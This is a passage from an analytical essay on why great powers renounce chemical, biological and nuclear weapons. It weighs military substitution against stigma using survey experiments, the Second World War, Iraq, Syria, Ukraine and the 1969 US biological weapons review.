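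As with substitutes, the remedy is evidence from before the decision. A historian who thinks that stigma lowered a weapon's value should look for officers' or engineers' estimates of what more money would have achieved. There should also be papers in which planners refused the money because they expected a legal or political prohibition. The stigma must predate the neglect, because if an army lost interest first and governments condemned the weapon afterwards, the norm only reflected a military judgement. The best evidence would be a private complaint, such as a general's confidential memorandum objecting that public opinion forbids a useful weapon.

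The normative explanation is harder to refute than the strict version of its rival because it requires only that stigma *can* produce restraint, which one well-documented case would establish. It would fail if, in case after case, armies had lost interest in the weapon before the stigma arose, private records contained only concerns about cost, performance and retaliation, and states openly used the weapon as soon as it became worth using.

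### What stigma predicts and substitution does not

If stigma matters, we would expect great powers to sometimes give up weapons that they want and cannot replace. One document suggests that the United States came close to this in the 1920s, when it pressed for a ban on gas even though naval advisers thought it "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage if gas warfare were abolished." But this doesn't show that the United States needed gas, and it did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975. The episode is therefore better evidence of its diplomats' position than of the country's willingness to be bound.

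The early nuclear age offers another test of stigma, though no treaty banned nuclear weapons. For about a decade the United States had a near-monopoly on them and thought its conventional forces were weak, but it did not use them in the crises over Berlin, Korea or the islands off Taiwan. In 1958, when Dulles seemed too eager to use them in the islands, State Department officials estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, which may have made him less eager. Price and Tannenwald cite these cases as evidence that deterrence alone does not explain non-use. They also concede that a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effect, disagreements over policy and luck played a part.

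The Gulf War fits both explanations, because the United States had conventional weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones and stigma was the reason to prefer them. American officials effectively ruled out nuclear weapons against Iraq, which could not have retaliated in kind. They generally explained that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral drawback.

If stigma restrains states, those that break a ban should also deny doing so. A state that avoids a weapon only because it has something better has no reason to be ashamed when it does use the weapon. In 1915 Germany openly defended its use of chlorine, arguing that gas was no crueller than shattering men with guns. In the 1980s Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it endorsed the general rule against gas. In 2013 Price observed that both sides in Syria denied having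 used chemical weapons. Open defence of gas has become rare, so the stigma has probably grown. Denial is good evidence that s is above zero, but it is poor evidence that s is large, because Iraq used gas anyway and lying may do a government little harm.

High compliance does not show which explanation is right. *Resistance is Not Futile* (Carpenter 2013) cites James Morrow's finding that states obeyed the rules on chemical and biological weapons better than other laws of war, in reply to people who think bans never work. But compliance would also be high if states had banned weapons they did not much want, as Downs and his colleagues warned. Carpenter's argument that the mine ban changed the behaviour of governments that never joined it is more useful, because such a change would be evidence of stigma if those governments still valued mines.

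The strongest evidence for a taboo would be restraint that continued after a weapon's military value changed. If a new design made a forbidden weapon much more useful, or much less harmful to civilians, an army that had relied on a substitute should want it back, and so should a public that had objected only to civilian deaths. If the weapon were truly taboo, they would still reject it. During the Gulf War, a few people argued that very small, accurate nuclear weapons could spare civilians, but officials did not take up the idea. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled that American experts in the 1970s rejected, without argument, a plan to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. Such reactions look like a taboo, though the experts who rejected the electricity plan were not giving up something needed to win a war.

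### Survey experiments on nuclear weapons

Because researchers cannot vary a weapon's value in a real war, some vary it in a fictional scenario and ask people what the government should do. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, did this with a sample of Americans. Respondents read a fictional news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory that was working on a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version of the report, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the chances were equal, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against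 the United States or its allies.

These results fit the substitution explanation well. Most people chose the conventional weapon when it was as good as the nuclear one, so stigma determined their choice when v was close to zero. Many switched once the nuclear weapon had a large advantage.

Sagan and Valentino then posed a harder choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. According to Washington Monthly, they gave three nationally representative groups of Americans mock Associated Press articles about a war with Iran. In one version, the president could either continue an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60 per cent approved of the bombing. About the same share approved when the expected deaths rose to two million, although fewer preferred the bombing to the invasion. With Janina Dill, they later found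 broadly similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians did significantly constrain American opinion. In other scenarios, support for nuclear use fell when respondents learned about its disadvantages. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that use variations of the Iran story. The experiments revealed no general human attitude to nuclear use, since answers depended heavily on context, ways of thinking and personal quirks.

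In survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, Schwartz (2024) found that support for a nuclear attack was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out than when the respondent's own government did. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. None of the fictional targets had nuclear weapons, however, so respondents had less reason to fear retaliation. American planners had long feared that people would object more when another country used the bomb. NSC 68, an influential policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that proportionately more Western Europeans would doubt it was just.

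Together the surveys are good evidence that public outrage would not reliably prevent a nuclear strike that seemed to save many soldiers. They are much weaker evidence about what restrains governments. The stigma in the inequality is the political damage that leaders *expect*, so Eisenhower and Dulles could be restrained by fear of a public reaction that might never have come. Leaders also have to think about allied governments and the next crisis. Reid Pauly studied Cold War war games and found that the American officials and experts who played them worried about both retaliation and their reputations.

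The survey stories also leave out the politics of a real decision. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments remove the real stakes, and they built their own around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In a real crisis, opponents of a strike would have time to organise and argue. More importantly for the normative explanation, respondents start with a working weapon with a set chance of success, so the surveys cannot test whether decades of stigma would have kept that weapon from being developed.

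### The charge that bans favour the strong

Some critics accept that stigma works but dislike its results. They argue that outlawing a few weapons as barbaric makes the bombs and missiles of rich states look respectable by comparison. The political scientist Thomas Smith, for instance, writes that the new law of war legitimises high-technology violence and attacks on infrastructure.

Price and Tannenwald, who want the taboos to survive, supply some of the best evidence for this charge. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq used fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it. Military officials compared the blast to that of a small nuclear weapon. The coalition also destroyed electricity and water systems, and vast numbers of civilians died from disease and from lack of food, water and medical care. No taboo covered either practice. Price and Tannenwald use the term "permissive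 effects" for the way a norm against one weapon can make it easier to use others that are just as destructive. In terms of the inequality, a ban raises the stigma on the forbidden weapon and may lower it on the substitute.

Governments with fewer weapons have made the same complaint. Several Arab states opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention because it would take away their gas while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal. They demanded that states give up all weapons of mass destruction, and did not defend the use of gas.

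Price concedes that the taboo on gas has helped make conventional weapons seem normal, but he denies that this makes it harmful. To prove harm, critics would have to show that governments would have done more about other kinds of killing without the taboo. He points out that in Syria, no country had taken meaningful action after about 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons, but some did after a gas attack killed about 1,400 people. That is a fair answer about Syria in 2013, but it does not show that the taboo has never distracted governments from other suffering.

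Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, replies to the critics and to those who think states ban only useless weapons. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions showed that the weapons' effects were inconsistent with legal principles that armies claimed to follow. She argues that the resulting treaties restrained American policy and weakened its legitimacy. The United States refused to join the mine ban, which would be odd if the ban served its dominance. The critics have a better case with gas, which all three great powers agreed to give up while keeping high explosives and nuclear weapons.

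## Chemical weapons

Armies used gas on an enormous scale in the First World War and have seldom used it since. The United States, China and Russia now belong to a treaty that forbids them even to own it. Devereaux thinks strong armies gave gas up because it is of little use to them. Price and Tannenwald think it would probably have become an ordinary weapon without the taboo against it. Both claims can be checked against what officers and ministers wrote at the time about what they thought gas could do.

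### Masks, explosives and movement

The military case against gas starts with how easily soldiers can protect themselves from it. In *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, the Harvard biochemist Meselson (1990) estimates that about one ton of the nerve agent sarin would cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across a square kilometre. That is roughly 300 heavy artillery shells or seven 500-pound bombs, though weather and terrain can change the amount tenfold. A good mask, suit, gloves and overboots protect a soldier almost completely against sarin, which is better protection than anything a soldier can wear against blast, fragments or flame.

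The protection is also cheap. Devereaux puts the price of a modern American mask at about $270 and a suit at about $200, while the soldier's rifle costs about $700. An army that pays for tanks can easily afford this equipment, which makes an enemy's thousands of tons of gas almost useless.

Devereaux also argues that a ton of high explosive does more than a ton of gas, and thinks First World War casualty figures make this clear, but the evidence is less one-sided than he suggests. According to Meselson, German ammunition and British casualty records for 1917 and 1918 indicate that gas shells and explosive shells caused about equal casualties. American records make gas look more effective, but a 1926 study by the Army's medical department attributed most recorded gas casualties to malingering. Meselson also concedes that gas can match or beat an equal weight of explosive against soldiers without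 masks, and can do much better if they are in foxholes. The advantage of explosives therefore depends heavily on whether the enemy has masks.

Casualties are a poor measure of a weapon's success. About 100,000 tons of gas caused some 3 per cent of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front. For more than a year, only Germany had mustard gas, the most effective agent of the war, but Meselson finds that this had no evident effect on the course of battle. Gas mostly hurt men who stayed where they were. When infantry left their trenches to attack, machine guns and artillery stopped them.

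Strong armies now try to avoid static fighting. Devereaux borrows the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of tactics, in which small units hide, disperse and move, and attackers go around strong positions faster than the defenders can react. Mustard gas can linger on the ground for days and obstruct the army that released it. Sarin clears quickly, but it is expensive and does not keep well. Gas is more useful in a static war between armies that lack the vehicles, training or trusted junior officers to fight by movement. Those armies are also the least likely to have masks.

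Gas might still be worth using to force an enemy into protective suits. Wearing the full American outfit feels like a 10-degree Fahrenheit rise in temperature, so soldiers doing heavy work in hot weather risk collapse. Meselson replies that trained units in temperate weather performed nearly as well in suits during field exercises. Slowing an enemy with gas can also put the attacker's own forces at risk. American planners once wanted a bomb called Bigeye that would spray nerve agent on damaged runways to slow the repair crews. Each mission would have risked an aircraft and its crew, while the defender could have made up the lost time with extra labourers.

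Gas masks lower the marginal value of gas only against enemies who have them. The claim that gas adds little against other enemies has to rest on explosives achieving the same result without it. Only the argument about explosives is a substitution explanation.

Between the world wars, two major powers used gas against people without masks. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians, many of whom went barefoot. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) quotes Soviet estimates that the gas caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties. Japan killed at least 2,000 people with gas in China and injured 35,000. Italy belonged to the Geneva Protocol, so law and stigma were not enough to stop it when gas was effective and the victims could not retaliate.

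### Europe, 1939 to 1945

Both sides in Europe stockpiled gas and expected the other to use it. Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why neither did, but staff officers were also sceptical of the weapon.

The best evidence comes from Britain in 1944. After V-1 flying bombs began to hit England, Churchill wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas. The historian Barton Bernstein describes the episode in *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985). Churchill told his advisers that it was absurd to consider morality and demanded a cold-blooded calculation of whether gas would help Britain. They answered that gas would divert aircraft from the more effective bombing of German cities and industry, would not be decisive, and would probably bring retaliation. Churchill complained in private that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors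 at the same time", and he gave way.

Churchill's advisers named conventional bombing as a substitute for chemical weapons before the decision, while he was pressing them for the opposite answer. Their advice is therefore unusually good evidence for the substitution explanation. But they also cited the risk of retaliation, and Churchill evidently thought the clergy had some influence.

Germany had a stronger reason to use gas. An American chemical-warfare expert concluded after the war that gas could have delayed the Allied landing in France by six months. Germany also had nerve agents unknown to the Allies. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began. Early victories with conventional weapons and a shortage of raw materials led Germany to neglect gas, and its armed forces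 feared Allied retaliation. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War*, written during the war, adds that mustard gas on the ground would have slowed Germany's own advance.

Legro's main explanation is military culture, by which he means an armed force's beliefs about the best way to fight. He sets it out in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and, with a focus on accidents, in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). British officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and let civilian chemists interfere. The Royal Air Force did not want to carry fewer explosive and incendiary bombs to make room for gas. German commanders prized rapid encirclement, and chemical munitions would have clogged their supply lines.

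He tests this by looking at how armies reacted when someone released gas by mistake or without authority. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed several Germans with mustard gas. The German army assumed the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 a German air raid on Bari, Italy, hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas spread through the harbour and the town, and the Allies tried to cover up the disaster instead of treating it as a reason to retaliate. By contrast, after German aircraft accidentally bombed London in 1940, Britain bombed Berlin.

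Legro's account weakens the claim that gas was simply a bad weapon. British tests in 1939 had suggested that it was "a potential weapon of great value", and he thinks the air force's faith in bombing kept it from seeing how badly its own campaign was going. If so, a substitute need only convince the officers who advise the government, even if it is no better than the weapon it replaces. But his evidence also gives little support to the normative explanation, since most of the dislike of gas he describes was about how armies wanted to fight rather than about cruelty or law.

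### The caves of the Pacific

Japanese soldiers on the Pacific islands fought from caves and tunnels that were hard to clear with shells and bombs. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been "enormously effective" there. They also argue that the United States had no retaliation to fear, but American planners did fear it until Germany surrendered.

In December 1943, after American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at the battle of Tarawa, Major General William Porter, head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to start using gas. He argued that American air superiority removed any danger of Japanese reprisals. Major General Thomas Handy, of the Army's Operations Division, replied that Germany might respond by gassing the troops due to land in France. The Army chief of staff, General George Marshall, considered gas again for the invasion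 of Okinawa in 1945. He later said the main obstacle was Britain's fear of German gas in the last weeks of the European war.

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, so this objection no longer applied during the last three months or so of the war. According to Bernstein's American Heritage article, the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan 7,500. Army planners thought Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but only to a limited extent. On 29 May, Marshall proposed that American forces use gas, possibly mustard, against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, also wanted to use gas. According to openDemocracy, the Chemical Warfare Service wrote a plan to use thousands of tons of it in the invasion of Japan.

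Officers of that service had an interest in promoting gas. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) quotes one of them, Brigadier General Alden Waitt, calling it "the most promising of all weapons" against cave defences. Marshall's support is better evidence, because he had no such interest. *Blood Gas Morality*, a 1945 Time report, describes a consensus among military thinkers that using gas in caves would save Allied lives.

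The other services disagreed. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, thought no chemical was as effective as high explosive, "hit for hit and pound for pound", though he was not talking specifically about caves. Air force leaders preferred to keep bombing Japanese cities.

President Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. The country had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, so this was only a political and moral commitment. Bernstein thinks Roosevelt's known opposition deterred some planners from even studying the use of gas. In June 1945, after Roosevelt's death, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, cited the pledge against Marshall's plan. Leahy had earlier told Roosevelt that gas and germ weapons would violate "every Christian ethic I have ever heard of". In opinion polls, nearly 40 per cent of the public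 supported using gas, and the Army believed it could persuade the rest.

Historians disagree about whether President Truman ever made a decision about using gas. Richard Frank, in the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* (2020), writes that Marshall asked Truman in May to approve gas against soldiers who refused to surrender, and that Truman refused because of Roosevelt's policy. According to Bernstein, Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman. If Frank is right, Truman cited a public promise when he denied his most senior general a weapon against an enemy with little ability to retaliate, which would be strong evidence for the normative explanation. If Bernstein is right, we know only that Marshall did not press the matter.

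Even if Frank is right, this case does not quite refute the strict version of the substitution explanation. Troops could clear caves with flamethrowers, explosives and close assault, though with heavy loss of life. Marshall wanted to avoid those losses, but he called gas useful rather than necessary, and the invasion plans did not depend on it. The Japanese also had gas masks, and at Okinawa Marshall had expected gas to exhaust them by forcing them to wear the masks for about a week. By August his staff were asking how many atomic bombs would be ready to support an invasion, and were told seven by 1 November.

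The restraint was also short, and Bernstein thinks Truman might have given in if the war had lasted into the winter. Still, military value alone does not easily explain why American troops could burn men alive in caves but not gas them, an oddity Legro also notes. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024), a survey-based study of American troops in the Pacific, found that those who had experienced tear gas in training were less willing to support the use of gas, so some of the aversion may have come from soldiers' own experience.

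### The Cold War and the 1991 decision

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents, so they probably did not think gas was useless. But influential studies for the US Army in the 1960s concluded that gas was generally much less effective than conventional weapons against protected troops. Meselson reports that supporters of gas then had to argue for it mainly as a way to slow the enemy down.

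Devereaux thinks nuclear weapons took over much of the role that remained for chemical weapons. American planners treated gas as a small step toward nuclear use, and Soviet planners seem to have seen it as a stopgap for when tactical nuclear weapons ran short, though he says he had trouble getting evidence on Soviet thinking. Some evidence points against this view. By the mid-1970s Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok nerve agents, some of which were up to eight times as deadly as VX in tests, and the United States was still making nerve-agent shells in 1990.

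President Nixon ruled out first use in 1969, so the official purpose of the American stockpile was to deter a gas attack by threatening to reply in kind. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut their arsenals by 80 per cent under mutual inspection, as *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons* recounts. The agreement still left both countries able to retaliate with gas.

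On 13 May 1991, Bush renounced chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation", from the day the planned convention came into force (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, called this a unilateral concession. It also objected that the United States had dropped its demand for inspections "any time, anywhere", and said the two changes had sped up the negotiations.

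Whether the substitution explanation fits this decision depends on which of the stockpile's two purposes one considers. There is good evidence, predating the decision by decades, that planners had ordinary high explosive as a replacement for killing enemy soldiers. This evidence includes the British advice of 1944 and the Army studies of the 1960s. The clearest evidence of a replacement for deterring a gas attack came later. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1993 to 1997, told Congress that the Gulf War had shown that deterrence did not require retaliation in kind. It would rest instead on protective equipment and "superior, overwhelming" military force. *Chemical Weapons*, a report on the legacy of that war, also concluded that only conventional retaliation was acceptable.

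The Gulf War ended about ten weeks before Bush's announcement, so officials could have learned this lesson in time. Iraq had used gas against Iranians for years but did not use it against the American-led coalition. Nobody can be sure what deterred it, and Iraqi leaders may have feared nuclear weapons as much as conventional ones. Shalikashvili did not specify precision weapons, and his phrase could include nuclear ones. Critics of the treaty warned that giving up gas would make the United States quicker to use nuclear weapons, implying that nuclear weapons would be the substitute.

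Bush himself said he wanted to speed up the talks and hoped that other countries would make the same commitment. In 1997 a supporter told a Senate hearing, recorded as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, that the treaty would help the American military by making other countries "follow our lead" and destroy their gas. In the inequality p × d + s > v, v was small because the United States had already decided to scrap most of its stock, and inspections raised p, the chance that its rivals would disarm too. Bush's own convictions may also have mattered. In his *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) he described a "deep and abiding personal interest" in the ban, and as vice president he had twice presented American proposals for it.

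Price accepts that the United States now has other ways to do what gas might do, but thinks the taboo kept armies from improving gas through use. The history of research supports him only partly, because the taboo may have kept armies from practising with gas but did not prevent a long search for better agents. According to Meselson, chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 and had found nothing better than the nerve and blister agents in the stockpiles of 1990.

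The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition on 7 July 2023, at an Army depot in Kentucky. Russia had announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its own declared stock. Devereaux notes that both countries have refused to give up landmines and cluster munitions, so he thinks they must have judged gas differently on military grounds. This comparison is one of his best arguments, since the same governments faced humanitarian campaigns against all three weapons. It isn't conclusive, because gas also carries an older and probably stronger stigma.

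### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983. Its attempt at a war of movement had failed, and it needed to stop massed infantry attacks by Iranian militiamen, many of whom had little training and no masks. Iran says it treated 60,000 soldiers for gas exposure. In 1988 Iraqi forces also gassed the Kurdish city of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people and injuring 10,000, according to the Carnegie Council.

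These figures do not show that gas won battles. Meselson thinks it may have worked locally against the militias, but Iran attributed only a very small fraction of its battle casualties to gas. He gives more weight to Iraq's advantage in tanks, artillery and aircraft, and to the purges that had removed thousands of Iran's professional soldiers.

The foreign response to Iraq's use of gas was weak. The Reagan administration, which was hostile to Iran, said little, and some of its officials suggested that Iran might have been responsible for Halabja. In July 1988, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas by telling foreigners that they lived on "a civilized continent". Iraq faced few consequences for breaking the rule, which is evidence that stigma was weak when a violation suited a great power.

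Syria's government had little military reason to respect the ban. It was fighting long sieges with too few soldiers, and as Devereaux points out, its alternative to gas was often a barrel filled with explosives and scrap metal. In August 2013 its forces killed more than 1,000 people with sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus. After the United States threatened force, Syria accepted a deal arranged by Russia, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered its declared stock.

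Syria then went on using gas. A sarin attack in Idlib province killed 83 people in 2017, and Carnegie Council cites estimates of at least 50 chemical attacks by 2018. Many involved chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully own but that the convention forbids anyone to use as a weapon. Price thought in 2013 that the outcry had strengthened the taboo, and the contrast with the silence over Iraq supports him. But the later attacks suggest that even this stronger stigma did not outweigh the value of gas to a government fighting for survival and protected by Russia at the UN Security Council.

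Iraq and Syria both fit the military argument well, but neither was a great power, so their use of gas cannot show what a strong army would do in a static war.

### Russia in Ukraine

By 2024 Russian and Ukrainian troops were fighting from trenches and dugouts along a slow-moving front. That May the US State Department said that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had also used riot-control agents as a method of warfare. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids both, although police may use riot-control agents. The department thought Russian forces probably wanted to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions.

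Dutch and German intelligence services reported in July 2025 that Russia was increasing its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. Dutch officials cited a Ukrainian count of about 9,000 chemical attacks, with more than 2,500 people reporting symptoms and at least three deaths. In three investigations between late 2024 and mid-2025, the OPCW's laboratories found the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Russia denies the accusations.

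The gas drives soldiers into the open, where guns and drones can kill them, and those deaths would not be included in the count of three gas deaths in 9,000 attacks. Meselson described the same tactic in Vietnam, where American forces used CS together with conventional weapons. Two great powers have found gas useful against people under cover. Gas used this way makes explosives more effective, so an army with plenty of explosives may still want it.

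This counts against Devereaux's conclusion that gas is basically useless to a modern army, but it fits his reasoning better, because he expects gas to be more useful in static wars. However, when a reader of his essay asked why neither side was gassing the other in Ukraine's static war, a reply in the comments said that both armies were still fighting in the modern style, so gas would change little. If defenders of the argument can explain non-use this way and explain use by pointing to the trenches, the argument can't be used to predict anything about Ukraine.

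The substitution explanation makes one clear prediction, that a great power's compliance should weaken when the weapon's marginal value rises. Russia's reported conduct matches it. The explanation would have been in serious doubt if Russia had needed gas, had no good alternative and still abstained. Russia's conduct is harder to square with the normative explanation, since a member of the convention appears to have broken it thousands of times for a modest tactical gain.

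Yet there is no sign that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield, although it knows how to make them. Britain blamed it for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with the nerve agent Novichok in England in 2018. Stigma may explain why Russia has kept to milder agents and denies using even those. Russia may also have too little nerve agent left for a campaign, fear how Ukraine's allies would respond, or doubt that nerve agents would achieve much against troops with masks.

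### How far substitutes explain the ban on gas

Military value explains more of this history than stigma does. Great powers gave up gas after decades of advice that explosives were at least as good against a protected enemy, and the reported violations came mostly where the victims lacked masks or the front had stopped moving. But much of the drop in gas's value came from masks, which are a defense rather than a substitute. A more accurate explanation than substitutes alone is that great powers accepted the ban because gas added little to what they could already do, and substitutes were one of several reasons for that.

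The events of summer 1945 come close to refuting the strict version of the substitution explanation, but they do not refute it. If Frank's account of Truman's refusal is correct, a public promise outweighed the real military value of gas for at least a few months. Stigma would then be able to restrain a great power from using a weapon that is useful but not essential, but the record on gas does not show that it could restrain a state from using a weapon it thought it needed to win.

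## Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced germ weapons without waiting for a treaty or asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States had a working germ-weapons programme at the time. Both countries also had huge nuclear arsenals, which appeared able to replace germ weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme ever known.

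### The American review of 1969

The US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in the spring of 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. By late October, the staff of the National Security Council had summarised the arguments. In their assessment, a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confine the effects or predict them reliably. The United States might be slow to detect an attack, and a biological counterattack would take still longer to make anyone ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

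Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, named the replacement more directly in a paper he sent Nixon on 17 November. Mauroni (2014) reprints it in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, with the minutes of the next day's meeting. One argument the paper lists for keeping only a research programme is that "our nuclear deterrent serves to deter strategic use of lethal BW" (biological warfare). Kissinger wrote the paper before the decision, so it is good evidence for the substitution explanation.

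Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured a purely defensive programme. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that germ weapons deterred others from using theirs and cost only $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would take two or three years to reactivate if it closed. Yet Wheeler also told Nixon that the United States would have to answer a germ attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, and that the chiefs didn't feel "as strongly about BW as about CW" (chemical warfare). This admission is more credible because the chiefs were the only agency that wanted to keep germ weapons.

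Officials discussed gas as well as nuclear weapons as alternatives to germ weapons. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear and retaliation another two. He thought it better to respond with gas than with nuclear weapons. Laird agreed that gas was a useful deterrent and worried about losing it, because people who opposed germ weapons tended to oppose chemical ones as well. He wanted the government to treat the two separately and renounce germ weapons, partly to protect the gas programme.

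The review is better evidence that biological weapons added little military value than that nuclear weapons were a substitute for them. Some of the staff's objections, such as that biological weapons act slowly and may spread out of control, would have applied even if nuclear weapons had never existed. The substitute explanation fits better for mass killing, which biological weapons could probably do but nuclear weapons could do faster.

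### Political and moral reasons

Officials repeatedly raised political consequences during the review. The staff called the political damage from keeping a full capability "unacceptable". Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the meeting that chemical and biological weapons were a general concern at the UN. Laird had told Kissinger by telephone that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". Nixon wanted a positive public statement and called public relations very important.

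Moral argument is hard to find in the minutes, but Nixon's public statements contain more of it. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he warned that germ weapons could cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. The statement did not mention nuclear weapons as a replacement. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon also spoke of weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but he was referring to gas and the Geneva Protocol.

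The inequality p × d + s > v reduces to s > v here, because Nixon acted alone. His decision did not make the Soviet Union disarm, so the United States faced the same harm, d, whether or not it kept its own biological weapons. Its position was v − s − d with them and −d without them. Since the staff thought v was close to zero, a fairly modest political penalty was enough to make renouncing them worthwhile.

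Stigma probably mattered most for incapacitating germs, which make people ill but seldom kill them. The staff thought these might give some advantage if the United States used them first against an "unsophisticated enemy" that could not retaliate. Some officials thought they could help in an amphibious landing. Kissinger replied in his paper that first use risked escalation and that most nations would consider it a violation of international law. Nixon gave up these weapons too. Their value was small, and American forces had other ways to take a beach, so his decision does not refute the strict version of the substitution explanation. But legal and political objections helped lead him to give up a weapon that officials thought had some use.

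The decision was also easier to reverse than Nixon's announcement implied. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* noted that, with a research base and the production plant in readiness, the United States "could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use". Reversal became harder over the next few years, as the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

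### A weapon for weaker states

Nixon may also have wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring germ weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile Third World states would use them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a large scale. On this account, Nixon renounced germ weapons partly to mislead other governments into thinking they were not worth the effort.

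The cynical version of the substitution explanation fits American interests well. A nuclear power gained little from biological weapons but could lose a good deal if many small states had them. The National Security Council staff noted that the agents were fairly cheap and that almost any industrial nation could make them.

Neither the staff nor Kissinger listed the fear of weaker states among the reasons for renunciation. A government worried mainly about other countries' biological weapons should also have been eager for a treaty, but Kissinger's paper recommended supporting Britain's draft only in principle until the government had settled questions such as verification. The fear of weaker states may well have influenced some officials, but these documents do not show that it decided the matter.

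### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. The programme became illegal when the convention came into force in March 1975.

The Soviet biological weapons programme included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, along with a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Others belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines as a cover for weapons work, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent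 within a year of receiving the order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with delivery systems, although its stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains rather than genetically modified ones.

In 1979 an accident at a military plant released anthrax spores over part of the city of Sverdlovsk and six villages beyond it. The strongest evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990, and raised it again up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure.

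Both superpowers joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had little early effect on their arsenals. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union expanded its own arsenal in violation of it. Because of the treaty, however, the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, and the American and British governments had a legal basis for demanding its closure.

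### Why nuclear weapons were not enough

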